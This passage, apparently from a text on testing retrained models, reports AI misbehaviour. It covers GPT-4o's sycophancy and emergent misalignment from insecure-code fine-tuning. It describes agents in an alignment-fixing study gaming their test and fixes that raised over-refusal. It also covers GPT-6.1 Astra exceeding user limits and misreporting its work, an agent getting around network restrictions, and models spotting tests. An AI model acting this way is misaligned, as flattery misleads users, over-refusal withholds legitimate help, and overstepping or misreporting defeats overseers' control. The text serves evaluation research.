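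UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed in principle in November 2026 to require equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. Congress still has to approve the agreement. ACAS X can use these broadcasts, but equipment can receive them without including it.

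## Reward and data changes in language models

Companies retrain language models in much the same way as other learned controllers, although nobody can describe a conversation as compactly as the developers of ACAS X could describe an encounter, with a few numbers such as the relative altitude and the two vertical rates. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the usual sequence. The company starts with a base model, which has already learned to continue text, and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with several reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

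A changed reward weight or a new set of training examples can also cause regressions in a language model, partly because every answer depends on the same parameters. A language model's operating envelope is far harder to list than a learned controller's. It includes every request a user might type in any language, everything earlier in the conversation and, if the model can use tools, every website and program it can reach.

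### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what happened.

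The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI writes in the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second account, it adds that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

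Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but small shifts towards flattery can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and two changes each shift the balance by 0.6 points towards flattery. The honest reply still leads by 0.4 with either change alone, but the flattering reply leads by 0.2 with both, so training favours it. To detect this, a test must measure flattery in the model trained with both changes.

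OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model, which use fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But their instructions didn't mention sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good evaluation and A/B test results, and released the model because the trial users had responded well.

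The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the metrics for such tests, and the update had added them to the reward. A model that learns to get more thumbs-up ratings by flattering users will probably also do better in the test. The other metrics, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, may favour an agreeable model too. OpenAI needed a task metric independent of the new reward, such as how often the model agrees with a user who is wrong.

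OpenAI mostly followed its release criteria, but they did not cover sycophancy. Its published guidelines, the Model Spec, discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release threshold for it. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI overrode the testers' warning, but it had no rule for how much weight to give one. It would probably have made the same release even if it had applied its existing thresholds more strictly.

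By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Under its new release rules, problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a release, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. Because the new tests cover a known failure, the rule about testers' judgment is more useful for catching behaviour that nobody has thought to measure.

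### Effects far from the training examples

OpenAI later traced a more harmless habit in its models, which had begun to mention goblins and other creatures, to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The company says it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures when training for that personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports OpenAI's finding that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

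The remaining third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality. Some of these were presumably legitimate, such as those in answers about fantasy games, but OpenAI found that a feedback loop in training had spread the habit to other styles. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, and switched the personality off in March 2026. A team that tested only the Nerdy personality because the new reward applied only there would have missed the spread.

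Training data can have a more serious effect of this kind. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also began to give toxic and otherwise problematic answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

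The experiment had two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect, so further training on code is not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code framed as educational, for instance as material for a lesson, didn't produce it either, so the context of the examples matters as well as the code. An engineer who checks only whether new training answers are technically correct could miss a difference that changes the model's behaviour on other subjects.

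The finding is a limited guide to ordinary fixes. The effect varied by model and was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The training data was also deliberately bad, whereas engineers making a targeted fix usually add examples they believe to be good. The experiment shows that narrow data can change behaviour broadly, but not how often a well-meant correction does so. It is still a good reason to include plenty of unrelated questions in the regression suite.

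### Automated fixes for ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide much more detailed evidence about side effects in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents propose and test fixes for ten faults in small language models, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with *jailbreaks* (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked. Each fix could use up to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

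For every fault, the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated

c = (score after the fix − score before) / (1 − score before)

which is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the fix closed. They combined the values for k benchmarks as a geometric mean:

(c₁ · c₂ · … · cₖ)^(1/k)

If a fix closes 60% of the gap on each of two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. The score is also zero if any benchmark gets worse. A large gain on one test therefore can't offset a loss on another, as it can in a weighted sum.

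Chen and colleagues scored one team of agents on a single benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The best fix closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark, and on a third it made the model worse, widening the gap by 11.9%.

With several benchmarks per fault, the agents improved the model on all ten faults. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For each fault, the model with the leading fix also outscored the original on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also tested the selected fixes with Petri, a program in which one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge model rates the worst behaviour in the conversation. The fixes reduced the target behaviour in almost all of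 these audits.

Chen and colleagues also audited a fix for deception from the bottom of the ranking. It had slightly improved the benchmarks, but its Petri harm score was 8.1 out of 10, worse than the 7.5 for the model before any fix. A fix from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, about the same as the winner's 5.7.

### What the capability checks could detect

To check for damage elsewhere, Chen and colleagues gave every retrained model 300 questions on college-level knowledge, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions, such as how to format the answer. They rejected a fix if the retrained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. The detailed results don't support a claim as broad as the one in Anthropic's summary, that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

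Instruction-following got worse after all ten selected fixes, and for five of them the loss was between 9.5 and 12 points. The fix for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a faulty measure of success, also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Chen and colleagues explain that their check rejects a fix only when a drop exceeds roughly 11 to 13 points, so passing it can rule out a large drop but can't show that a capability is unchanged. If the fixes had no effect on instruction-following and the results were independent, all ten would show a loss about once in 1,000 times. The results aren't fully independent, because all ten tests used the same 200 prompts, but the pattern is hard to explain as chance.

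A paired comparison would have been more sensitive, and the repeated prompts make one possible. Suppose a fix turns 29 of the 200 answers from right to wrong and 9 from wrong to right, a net loss of 10 percentage points. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.002, yet the check that Chen and colleagues used would probably accept the fix.

The ten main experiments also didn't measure whether a fix for one fault made any of the other nine worse. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two larger experiments in which they used a Petri audit to check every retrained model for ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. They also rejected models that became incoherent, refused harmless requests more often or showed more signs of recognising the test.

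In the experiment with GLM-4-32B, a model several times larger than those in the main study, the agents submitted 340 versions that received a score. The score multiplies the share of the ten behaviours that improved by the geometric mean of those improvements, so closing a fifth of the gap on all ten gives a score of 20. Nine of the ten best accepted versions improved on every behaviour, so fixing one of these faults evidently doesn't have to make another worse.

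The larger side effect was excessive refusal, which was not one of the ten behaviours. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 refused too many harmless requests. One of these 69 scored 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted version, and was safer on nine of the ten behaviours. It would have been chosen if the evaluation had covered only harmful behaviour. Even the best accepted version may refuse slightly more than the original model. Its rating for excessive refusal was 1.047 on a scale from 1 to 10, up from 1.011 before training, and the lower end of its confidence interval was exactly at the limit. Because it was the best of 340 attempts, it may have passed partly by luck.

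A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of the study's 1,601 proposals. In 26 of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39, but the cheating shows why a team should limit how often designers can consult a test, including when the designers are programs.

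In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best result closed 65% of the gap on the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether such gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays a report by The Wall Street Journal, the new model was better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, but worse at staying within the limits users set and less reliable in explaining what it had done. In some tests it continued without asking for permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi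 Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet" the company's bar for safety and alignment.

This time OpenAI had tests for the behaviour that got worse, and their results could stop a release. The gain in persistence did not make up for the loss. OpenAI had also added such a test earlier in development, and its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the preceding model, mentions an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

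The press reports give no scores or thresholds for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how large the regression was or whether OpenAI set its limits before seeing the results. OpenAI had not identified the cause when it announced the decision. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will investigate, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. In a separate training incident on 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions. OpenAI said that this incident involved a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

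### Where language models differ from physical controllers

Much of the procedure for physical controllers, including paired comparisons and hidden test cases, also works for language models. But the results are harder to interpret, for three reasons.

**Models may recognise a test.** An artificial conversation may contain clues that it is a test, whereas a care robot receives much the same sensor readings in a realistic trial as in use. A model that recognises these clues could behave well only during the evaluation, and retraining could improve the test results by making the model better at spotting tests. To check for this, Chen and colleagues had a judge rate each conversation from 1 (no sign of awareness) to 10 (the model says unprompted that it is being tested). Both of their original models scored almost exactly 1. But the judge can rate only what appears in the conversation, so a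 low score doesn't prove that a model failed to recognise the test.

**The graders are often models too,** because no formula determines whether a reply is manipulative in the way a simulator can calculate the distance between two aircraft. In the Petri audits of the main study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted the conversations and judged them. Such a judge can systematically miss problems. Chen and colleagues point out that a judge will rate a babbling model as harmless, because the text contains nothing objectionable. They therefore measured coherence with a simple rule based on word count and repetition.

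Engineers have to freeze the grader along with the prompts, as they would any other scoring code. They should also have people check a sample of the grades from both versions of the model, because the grader may give the new model's answers better marks if they are more polite but equally harmful.

There is no agreed way to divide a language model's conversations into cells. Engineers could divide them by 20 topics, ten languages, five lengths and four levels of access to tools, which makes 4,000 cells. Demonstrating a 95% success rate takes 59 failure-free runs per cell, or 236,000 conversations in total. Another team could choose different divisions with equal justification. Testing every cell would still have missed the fault in GPT-4o unless the team had also thought to measure sycophancy.

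A random sample of real conversations removes the need to choose cells, if users' privacy can be protected. It supports claims about average use but may contain very few rare, sensitive conversations. The mix of conversations also changes over time. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A sample from the previous year would have included too few of the conversations in which sycophancy could do the most harm.
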